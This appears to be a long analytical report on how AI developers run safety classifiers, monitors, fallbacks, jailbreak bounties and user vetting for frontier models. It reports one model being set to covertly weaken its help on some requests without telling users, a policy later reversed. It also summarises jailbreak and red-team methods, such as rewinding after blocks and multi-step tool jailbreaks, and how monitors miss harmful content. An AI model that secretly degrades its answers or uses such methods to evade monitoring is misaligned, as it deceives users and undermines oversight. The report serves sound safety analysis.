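Parallel classifiers are the easiest to maintain, because a developer can retrain one and leave the rest alone. This simplifies changes like Anthropic's August 2026 rewrite of the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. A developer can replace a specialist in a routed system just as freely, but adding a domain also means training the filter to recognise it. Retraining a merged classifier on new biology examples changes weights that it also uses for cyber and chemistry, so the developer has to test all three domains again. Freezing most of the model and training only the part that computes the biology score avoids this problem, but it limits how much the classifier can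 learn.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI has published the most detail about a routed system. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same two stages for biology as the later GPT-5 card. A fast topic filter runs first, and then a reasoning model, called the monitor, places replies in the taxonomy. The system covers all of the agent's traffic and runs several times in each turn, checking the user's message, calls to outside tools and the final output.

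In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design, with a filter and taxonomy for cybersecurity.

| | Biology, July 2025 | Cyber, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter: recall | 96.0% | Over 90% |
| Topic filter: share of flags that are right | 73.7% | Not reported |
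| Monitor: recall on hard examples | 83.8% | 77.8% on prompts, 88.8% on replies |
| Monitor: share of flags that are right | 64.7% | 37.1% on prompts, 24.1% on replies |

The filter only has to recognise that an exchange concerns biology. OpenAI tested it on a sample that resembled everyday traffic, with machine-generated labels. Its recall was 0.960 and its precision 0.737, so on this sample it escalates about 1.3 exchanges for every one that concerns biology (0.960 / 0.737). The monitor has to tell dangerous biology from the rest, and its figures come from deliberately hard examples that experts labelled by hand.

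Multiplying the two recalls for biology gives 80%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous exchanges that the system catches. The filter's 96% recall is for biology in general. It probably catches more than 96% of plainly worded requests for help with a pathogen, because they are more obviously biological than the average biology question, but it may catch far fewer of the requests disguised as another subject. The 84% was measured on examples that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so it is weak evidence of recall on plainly worded requests.

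Checking both the prompt and the reply gives the system two chances to catch a harmful exchange. If the cyber monitor's misses on prompts and replies were independent, about 2.5% of the harmful exchanges that reached it would pass both checks (0.222 × 0.112). The true share is probably higher, because a disguised prompt often produces a disguised reply and the misses then overlap.

OpenAI set the cyber filter's threshold for a recall of at least 90%, compared with 95% for biology, which allowed it to miss twice the share of harmful traffic. This was probably because ordinary programming overlaps with security work, and a stricter target would have sent much more of a coding model's traffic to the monitor. About three in four of the cyber monitor's flags on replies were also wrong, compared with about one in three for the biology monitor. These shares depend heavily on how many harmful examples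 a test set contains, and the two test sets differ, so they don't measure how much harder cyber is to classify.

Red-teamers found many gaps in the cyber monitor. In one campaign, they spent 2,151 hours looking for prohibited content that it let through, and expert labellers confirmed 132 misses. In another campaign of 1,375 hours, they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a single-message jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. Because the monitor was only one of several safeguards, OpenAI decided that the red-teamers' jailbreaks should not delay the launch.

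### How OpenAI's arrangement changed

GPT-5.3-Codex also had OpenAI's biology safeguards, so OpenAI had to monitor the same traffic for two domains. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes a single design for cyber, biology and chemistry. Several topic classifiers run on each conversation. Some use the main model's activations, and others are updated versions of classifiers from earlier models. If any classifier flags the conversation, the system escalates it to the monitor.

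Escalating an exchange when any filter flags it suits the first stage, because later stages never see what the first stage misses. If one filter misses 4% of biology exchanges, another misses 5%, and their misses are independent, only 0.2% of biology exchanges get past both.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. At launch, it reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledged that they could inconvenience benign users. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from stricter settings.

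In Astra, activation classifiers also reduce the delay in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it, then either blocks or resumes it, so only suspicious replies are delayed. However, as with any probe, each model needs its own classifiers, so a company with four models and three domains could have twelve to keep up to date.

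The monitor is easier to revise. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text violates it. A developer can change the policy for one domain by editing its text, without touching the others. However, OpenAI notes in its technical report that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of compute, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform it. A classifier trained for a single domain may therefore be the better choice where the rules rarely change.

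The arrangement may have changed again since Astra's release, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for several newer models, including GPT-6 Cyber.

### How false positives add up

Suppose three classifiers run in parallel and each wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate exchanges. That is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system flagged in its shadow deployment, counting correct and mistaken flags together. If the three make their mistakes independently, the share of legitimate exchanges that at least one of them flags is:

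1 − (1 − 0.0005)³ ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

The total can't be higher than 0.15%, whatever the relationship between the classifiers. It would be lower if they tended to flag the same exchanges, and 0.05% if they always did.

A false-flag rate of 0.15% per exchange is hardly noticeable in a short conversation, but an AI agent working on a long task can go through hundreds of exchanges. The chance of at least one false flag in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)ⁿ if the exchanges are independent.

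| Exchanges in the session | One classifier | Three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 1% | 3% |
| 200 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 78% |

For a legitimate 200-exchange session to have only a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, each of the three classifiers could wrongly flag only about one legitimate exchange in 60,000, which is one-thirtieth of 0.05%.

Exchanges in one session are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same person working on the same task, often with the same files. If a classifier wrongly flags one step of a penetration test, it will probably flag the next step too. The average is still 0.3 false flags per session (200 × 0.0015), but the flags are concentrated in fewer sessions. The share of sessions with a false flag is therefore probably below 26%, and the affected sessions tend to have several.

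Suppose one session in twenty concerns security or laboratory work, and the false positive rate per exchange is 2% in those sessions and about 0.05% in all others. The average is still 0.15%. About 14% of all 200-exchange sessions would then have at least one false flag, but 98% of the specialist sessions would. The 26% figure therefore overstates the problem for most users and greatly understates it for a penetration tester or a microbiologist.

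Agent sessions may also have a higher average rate than the chat traffic on which a developer measured its classifiers, because the sessions contain long files and tool output, and a system like OpenAI's checks each turn at more than one point. A higher rate would push the share of affected sessions back up.

Routing reduces the total false positive rate if the specialist classifiers stay the same, because the cyber classifier no longer runs on a conversation about cell cultures and can't wrongly flag it. With a merged classifier, the developer can cap the false positive rate for all domains together. If the cap is 0.05% instead of 0.15%, the three domains have to share that 0.05%, and recall falls in at least one.

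### A toxin question

Suppose a user asks for help handling a plant toxin in the laboratory. The biology classifier scores the exchange 0.45, because the toxin has a biological source but the question doesn't involve an organism. The chemistry classifier scores it 0.40, because most of its training examples were about synthetic chemicals. With thresholds of 0.5, neither classifier flags the exchange, even though both scores are high enough to be suspicious.

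Training a single classifier on biological and chemical examples together is sounder than merging the two scores, because it can learn how suspicious a toxin question is as a whole. If the scores were independent estimates of two separate dangers, the chance that at least one was real would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.67, and the system would flag the exchange. But both classifiers are responding to the same few facts about the same poison, so this calculation counts the evidence twice. Applied to all traffic, it would flag many legitimate toxicologists.

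A topic filter that can send a question about a toxin to only one specialist classifier could produce a worse result. If it sends the question to a chemistry classifier whose written policy leaves toxins to biology, that classifier may correctly classify the question as out of scope and let it through.

OpenAI largely avoids this problem for Astra by treating biology and chemistry as one domain. Its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent was less consistent. The published high-risk category covered only self-replicating biological agents, but OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices with questions about both anthrax, a bacterial disease, and abrin, a plant toxin that does not replicate.

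Merging scores works best when the classifiers assess the same danger using different evidence, which is why Anthropic could usefully combine a probe's score with that of a classifier that reads the text. Averaging scores across separate domains is a mistake because an obvious cyberattack scoring 0.95 for cyber, 0.02 for biology and 0.01 for chemistry would average 0.33 and get through.

### Bioinformatics code

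Biologists write a lot of software, and a cyber classifier could flag some of it as malware or a large-scale scan. For example, a program that compares thousands of virus genomes might send rapid automated queries to public databases, and its code might refer to viruses, payloads and vectors (in biology, carriers of genetic material). If the classifiers run in parallel, the cyber classifier could block the researcher even though the biology classifier flags nothing.

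The more serious error occurs when the biology is dangerous. Suppose the program would help someone alter a pathogen. A filter that picks one topic might send the exchange to the cyber classifier because it is almost entirely code. That classifier detects no attack on any computer and clears the exchange, and no biology classifier checks it.

OpenAI's taxonomy can cover such cases because its low-risk category also excludes explanations that would directly enable computational research. Its examples of weaponization include evading DNA suppliers' checks, which could also look like a software problem.

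A routed system should therefore send an exchange to every specialist classifier whose topic it matches. This takes little extra compute: if one in ten of the escalated exchanges in the invented example went to two specialists, the compute used would rise from 0.11 to 0.12 units. The system should block the exchange if any specialist flags it, since a program can be harmless to computers and still help someone make a weapon.

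The system should compare each classifier's score with the threshold for its own domain, although this method is often called taking the highest score. Suppose the developer wants a wider safety margin in biology, so the threshold is 0.7 for cyber and 0.2 for biology. An exchange that scores 0.6 for cyber and 0.3 for biology should trigger only the biology safeguards, even though its cyber score is higher.

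### A project split into parts

None of these rules catches a harmful project that a user has spread over several conversations that each look harmless. Splitting the project between domains makes it even harder to detect, because each specialist classifier covers only part of it. If a developer counts suspicious exchanges separately for cyber, biology and chemistry, each count could be too low to stand out, so it makes sense to keep one record per account across all domains.

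Such a record can include scores too low to trigger a block. Suppose 1% of an ordinary user's exchanges score above 0.3, and the system sends an account for review after ten such scores in 200 exchanges. If exchanges were independent, only about one ordinary user in 25,000 would reach ten by chance, while an attacker whose every request scored 0.35 would be sent for review after ten requests. But if 30% of a virologist's exchanges score above 0.3, she would typically be sent for review after about 33 exchanges. The rule detects sustained interest in a sensitive subject but doesn't identify its purpose, so a developer needs to know something about the account holder.

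Waiting for several flags also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, if exchanges are independent, a 200-exchange session has about a 4% chance of at least two false flags, compared with 26% for at least one. However, the first harmful reply may get through. This is acceptable when an attacker needs sustained help, but not when one answer could do great harm, so a developer would normally still block the worst content immediately and use the count for the rest.

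OpenAI uses both approaches. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it tracked each account's risk over time through a system of strikes, with expert reviews as strikes accumulated, in keeping with its practice of assessing cyber risk over whole operations. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, it added blocks on individual messages for users who are covered by a zero-data-retention agreement and have not joined its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. For other users, it continued to monitor usage and act against malicious users afterwards. This division makes sense because a developer that keeps no record of a customer's traffic has little history to examine and has to rely more on each message.

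For Astra, OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context about accounts it considers high-risk, to help them catch cyber abuse. This limits the extra computation for reading long histories to the accounts where it is most likely to matter.

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send requests from thousands of people through one account, and a combined count would mix them together. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. Conversely, one attacker may open several accounts, each with a short and innocent history. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for and says it takes measures against people who return under new accounts.

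There is little published evidence that account-level detection works. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two days of its red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. But people who spend whole days attacking a biology safeguard are easy to notice. OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of help, and its test did not include anyone who spread requests over that long a period.

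## What happens when a classifier fires, and when one fails

When a classifier's score passes the threshold, the developer has to choose how the system responds. The choice determines how fast the classifier must be and how much a mistaken flag harms an innocent user. Developers can combine six main responses. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Response | Delay it can tolerate | What a false positive costs the user |
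|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | About a second before the reply begins | The whole answer |
| Stop a reply midway | Almost none, because the user is already reading | The rest of the answer, and perhaps a half-finished task |
| Fall back to a weaker model | About a second, plus the time the weaker model needs to start again | Some quality |
| Allow and log | Hours or days | Some privacy, because the company keeps a record |
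| Send to human review | Hours to weeks | More privacy, because a stranger reads the conversation |
| Restrict the account | Days, or less during an attack | Everything the user does with the account, including harmless work |

The less a response harms an innocent user, the more readily the system can use it. Under the formula for the safety margin, a developer should act when the probability of misuse is greater than B / (B + M), where B is the harm of a mistaken flag and M is the harm of a miss. Suppose M is 99. If B is 1 for a refusal, the developer should refuse when the probability is above 1%. If B is 0.2 for a fallback, the threshold is 0.2%, and if B is 50 for a suspended account, it is 34%. This example uses invented numbers and is based on the assumption that each response prevents the same harm, but it shows why one classifier can trigger different responses at different scores.

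Stopping midway is hardest on people who use the model as an agent, because the agent may already have changed some of their files. The stop can also come late. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to the Fable 5 system card, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early turns may have been mostly preparation, since according to Anthropic's launch post the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations.

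### Why later review can be slow and thorough

If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes ten seconds, the system must either hold the text back for ten seconds or let 500 tokens, most of a page, reach the user before the check finishes. A live classifier therefore has to return a result almost immediately, using only the conversation so far.

Because no user is waiting for the result of a later review, the developer can run a larger model, compare the conversation with others from the same account, and wait for requests that make the purpose clearer. It can also search old traffic for a jailbreak it learned about only recently. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule makes this possible for its strongest models. To limit the loss of privacy, the company logs every time an employee opens the data and doesn't train new models on it.

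Review after the model has replied can still interrupt a long project. If an attacker needs three weeks of help and the review takes two days, the developer can withhold most of that help. But the review comes too late if the attacker needs only one reply. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

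### What the user sees after a fallback

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal.

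In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

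The classifiers also check files, search results, stored memory and anything else the model reads, so a programmer can trigger a fallback without typing a sensitive word.

Companies that build products on Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up. When a classifier blocks a request, their software receives a response with a normal success code and a stop reason. A program that ignores the stop reason could mistake the block for a finished answer.

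A mistaken flag can also cost money. If the block comes midway, the user pays Fable 5's rates for the text up to that point and separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic credits the cost of having Opus reprocess the conversation. It also charges for some blocked biology requests to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Press coverage also cited 0.03% of traffic, but this was Anthropic's estimate for a separate safeguard on AI development. That figure is also a share of traffic, not sessions. If one request in a 200-request session leads to a fallback, the whole session counts towards the share of sessions, but only that request counts towards the share of traffic.

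The 5% figure is for Fable 5 in June. In July a new cyber classifier increased flags on ordinary coding, and in August the biology rewrite removed most biology-related fallbacks. Neither announcement gives a new overall share.

### When a weaker model is a safe substitute

Falling back to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model lacks the dangerous capability. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so falling back to it gives an attacker nothing new. How much capability an attacker loses depends on the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured this gap using Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with its safeguards off.

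| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% of attempts | 8.8% of attempts |
| ExploitBench, average number of 16 milestones reached | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Open-source projects in which the model at least gained the ability to write to memory | 32.4% of targets | 18.2% of targets |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% of tasks | 78.1% of tasks |

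A fallback therefore removes most of the ability to write browser exploits but very little of the ability to reproduce known flaws. This is consistent with Anthropic's policy of treating exploit development as more dangerous than finding flaws that other models can also find.

Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards, but they are much weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get each model to complete short offensive tasks and could rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that slightly older Opus models could usually complete. An attacker with a simple goal therefore has little reason to attack Fable 5, and the fallback is safe mainly for tasks too hard for Opus.

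By autumn 2026, Anthropic was using different fallback models for different domains. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains most of the scheme.

| Model the user chose | Cyber requests fall back to | Biology and chemistry requests fall back to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
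| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

Opus 5 can answer the biology questions because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends its dual-use requests to Opus 5. Both Opus models block distillation requests outright. A weaker answer would not help, because Anthropic wants to withhold the model's reasoning itself.

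This fallback scheme requires a developer to keep an old model running for as long as it needs a weak one. As the main models improve, a mistaken flag also hurts the user more, because the fallback model's answer falls further short of the main model's. One way around this is to make a new model that is strong in general but weak in the dangerous field. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, and the model falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. But Opus 5 still falls back for exploit generation and penetration testing, so leaving out those tasks did not remove the need for a classifier.

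A weak model can also become stronger without any change to its weights. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) attributes part of these models' power to the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and directs its work. It reports that a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cyber results with a much smaller model and a better harness, and that another group matched Fable's performance with several cheaper models working together. These reports are brief and lack detailed measurements, but they point to a gap in the case for fallback. Anthropic used the same harness to compare Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test, whereas an attacker would choose the harness that makes Opus perform best.

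### The safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping other companies develop the most advanced language models. This lies outside the three hazard domains, but the dispute over it changed how Anthropic responds to a flag. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its help with such requests without notifying users. The original wording, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed methods including rewriting the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which change a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

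Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that serves monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it would sabotage for everyone else. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* cites a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the filters were already affecting its programming work.

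There is a reasonable argument for hiding a safeguard. An attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt failed and can keep rewording the request until it is no longer blocked. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to work out whether a poor answer is due to interference or an ordinary mistake.

Innocent users also can't tell when a hidden safeguard has weakened an answer. They may build on that answer for weeks, and a programmer might install a security fix that the model had deliberately weakened. A visible fallback would let them rephrase the question, use another model or report the error. Hidden safeguards also make false positives almost impossible for outsiders to count, and they give users reason to suspect that any poor answer, even on an unrelated subject, was weakened on purpose.

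Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June it revised the system card so that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to an Opus model. Willison (2026) welcomed the change, but thought dropping the whole category of refusals would be much better. Anthropic kept the category and later added a similar classifier to Opus 5.5.

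### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 became public, because the Amazon researchers had found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, a second researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards also alarmed the administration. The administration concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

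The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone on 12 June.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the finding with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* cites a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the government had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

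The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may still provide information in a very small share of cases, but Anthropic considers that information too general to help an attacker. The company also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

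The 99% is recall on one known technique, so it is little guide to how the classifier performs against a different one. CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards also suggests that the Amazon finding had not exposed a general weakness. The new classifier affects people with no connection to the dispute because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported. Anthropic's announcement does not quantify the increase, so readers can't compare the extra false positives with the misuse that the change prevented, which was close to nothing by the company's own account.

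### Complaints from security researchers and developers

Security researchers had complained about Fable 5's restrictions before the withdrawal. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security group. She wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, found that asking for secure code was enough to be switched to a weaker model. He suspected that the system was reacting to keywords.

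After the return in July, software developers had similar problems. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, terms such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file could cause a block or a fallback. Some of these are everyday programming terms. In Rust, for example, "unsafe" marks code in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks.

Fable 5's cyber safeguards are a cascade like the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, with a probe followed by a classifier that reads the text, rather than a list of forbidden words. 10a Labs, which attacked the safeguards for Anthropic for about 20 hours, found that they detected the broader pattern of an operation as well as risky keywords. The complaints can still be accurate, because a classifier that learns from examples of attacks will associate security vocabulary with danger, and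 with a wide safety margin, a weak association may be enough for a flag. The classifiers also check files, so a project full of such terms could trigger a flag at almost any step.

Anthropic didn't dispute that the safeguards were too strict. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them as fast as possible. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

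The later changes gave these users part of what they wanted. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model will let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 does, but its safeguards are meant to block the same risky dual-use work as before. This should help developers who want to check their own programs for flaws, though penetration testers who need a working exploit will still get Opus 4.8.

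### How outsiders look for failures

Developers cannot count a classifier's misses from its flags, so they pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than one that works for a single task, because the attacker can reuse it at every step of an operation.

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The Anthropic system card gives details that make this result less impressive. The company ran the programme with Gray Swan, a firm that organises such contests, in two parts:

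- In the public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, but with a different probe.
- In the private contest, people attacked Fable 5 itself. They made only about 2,000 submissions and found nothing.

Anthropic estimates that the public contest accounts for about 1,000 hours, so nearly all the reported effort went into attacking a different model. The estimate implies one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might be able to do both. Anthropic acknowledges these limits. Its automated attacker could rewind, which makes the 5% success rate a useful addition to the bounty results.

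Specialists got further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions. In about two more days, it extended the jailbreak to tasks where the model uses tools over several steps, and sometimes got the model through multiple steps of a malicious task. It had not reliably completed a long task by the time Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time it needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were relative to others. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier approach to the launch version and got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

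These results fit Anthropic's stated expectation that the safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That standard is modest, and it is enough only if the company notices a successful attack and updates the classifier quickly. After the withdrawal, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. It also announced a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

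Government testers get help that a real attacker lacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes early versions of its classifiers, models with and without protection, internal documents and direct access to classifier scores. With the scores, testers can see how close a blocked attempt came to getting through, not only that it failed. With an unprotected model, they can check whether a poor answer is due to the safeguards or the model's own limits. This access helps them find weaknesses sooner, so an outsider might need longer to find the same ones.

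Bounties and government tests complement each other, because a bounty attracts many people with different ideas, while a small expert team can study one system for months. Anthropic credits the government institutes with finding a universal jailbreak that led it to redesign its safeguards, because patching that one method would have left the underlying weakness in place.

### Grading a jailbreak

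The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a company and a government could disagree completely about how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners. The scale uses four axes to grade jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

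| Axis | What it measures | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many offensive tasks |
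| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user needs great skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to an initial level. One example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A harmless database attack from common tutorials is at the other end of the scale, at CJS-0.

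The initial level is a minimum. Reviewers can raise it if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. They can also raise it if a single output is severe enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This exception is needed because adding the scores gives a low grade to a secret, narrow technique that takes great skill, even if one well-funded group could do enormous damage with it.

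If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would be. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021 would get a more severe grade, while the same jailbreak today would get CJS-0. A grade is therefore valid only for the date it was assigned, and a jailbreak can become less severe without being fixed if other developers release stronger models.

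Under the same rule, the Amazon finding would probably be graded CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same in Anthropic's tests. Yet it led to a worldwide suspension of almost three weeks. A shared scale might have prevented the suspension, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a definition that gives the episode a low grade. The grade depends on the comparison with other models, so an institute such as CAISI or AISI should be able to repeat that comparison.

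The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks. Capability gain would be harder to measure in biology, because testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer but can't safely grow a dangerous pathogen to test the model's advice.

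## How users and organisations are vetted

Vetting can establish four separate things that the text of a request can't prove.

| What vetting can establish | Evidence that bears on it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who the person is | A physical photo ID, a live selfie | The person may have no professional need for the access |
| That the organisation exists and does the work it claims | A registration number, accreditations, published research, redacted test reports | One of its employees may have other plans |
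| That the particular work is authorised | Advance permission from someone with authority over the systems, or a research purpose that fits the institution's mission | The user may go further than the permission allows |
| That the access is secure against theft and sharing | Strong login checks, short-lived credentials, managed devices, regular reviews of who has access | The controls may exist only on paper |

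Good evidence on one of these points gives a developer little information about the others. A passport ties the penetration tester's account to a real person, and an accreditation makes it likely that the tester's employer breaks into systems for paying clients. Neither shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack. And if a thief copies the credentials that connect the firm's software to the model, the thief can use the model too, however carefully the developer checked the firm's users.

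The vaccine scientist has no client to authorise her work, so the closest equivalent is approval from her own institution, for example through its biosafety committee.

Developers can check people and organisations against outside records before granting access. Anthropic asks for links to sources such as public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's. Developers rely heavily on signed statements, contracts and monitoring for authorisation and security, because these depend much more on what people do after approval.

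### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme for security professionals originally had a single level. People with a legitimate defensive purpose could apply free of charge for looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, provided they accepted data retention. The same permissions had to suit both a freelance bug hunter and a team that tests power grids. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added the more capable Mythos models to all of them.

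| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, responding to incidents, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
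| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence required | Identity or business verification, a description of the security work | Business verification, a description of the work, proof of a genuine testing team or firm | Business verification, proof of authority to test such systems, a list of activities that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
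| User limit | None by default for organisations; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant login, API keys replaced at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
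| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews longer | None |

Programmers who review code, install patches or look for flaws in their own source code don't need to apply. It is less clear whether malware analysts do, because Anthropic's July policy classes their work as benign, but Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may interrupt that work for users without a tier.

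Most companies that run critical infrastructure belong in the Defense tier, because their security staff mainly protect their own systems. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for teams that need to test such systems by attacking them, and gives flight operating systems, power grids and transfers between banks as examples.

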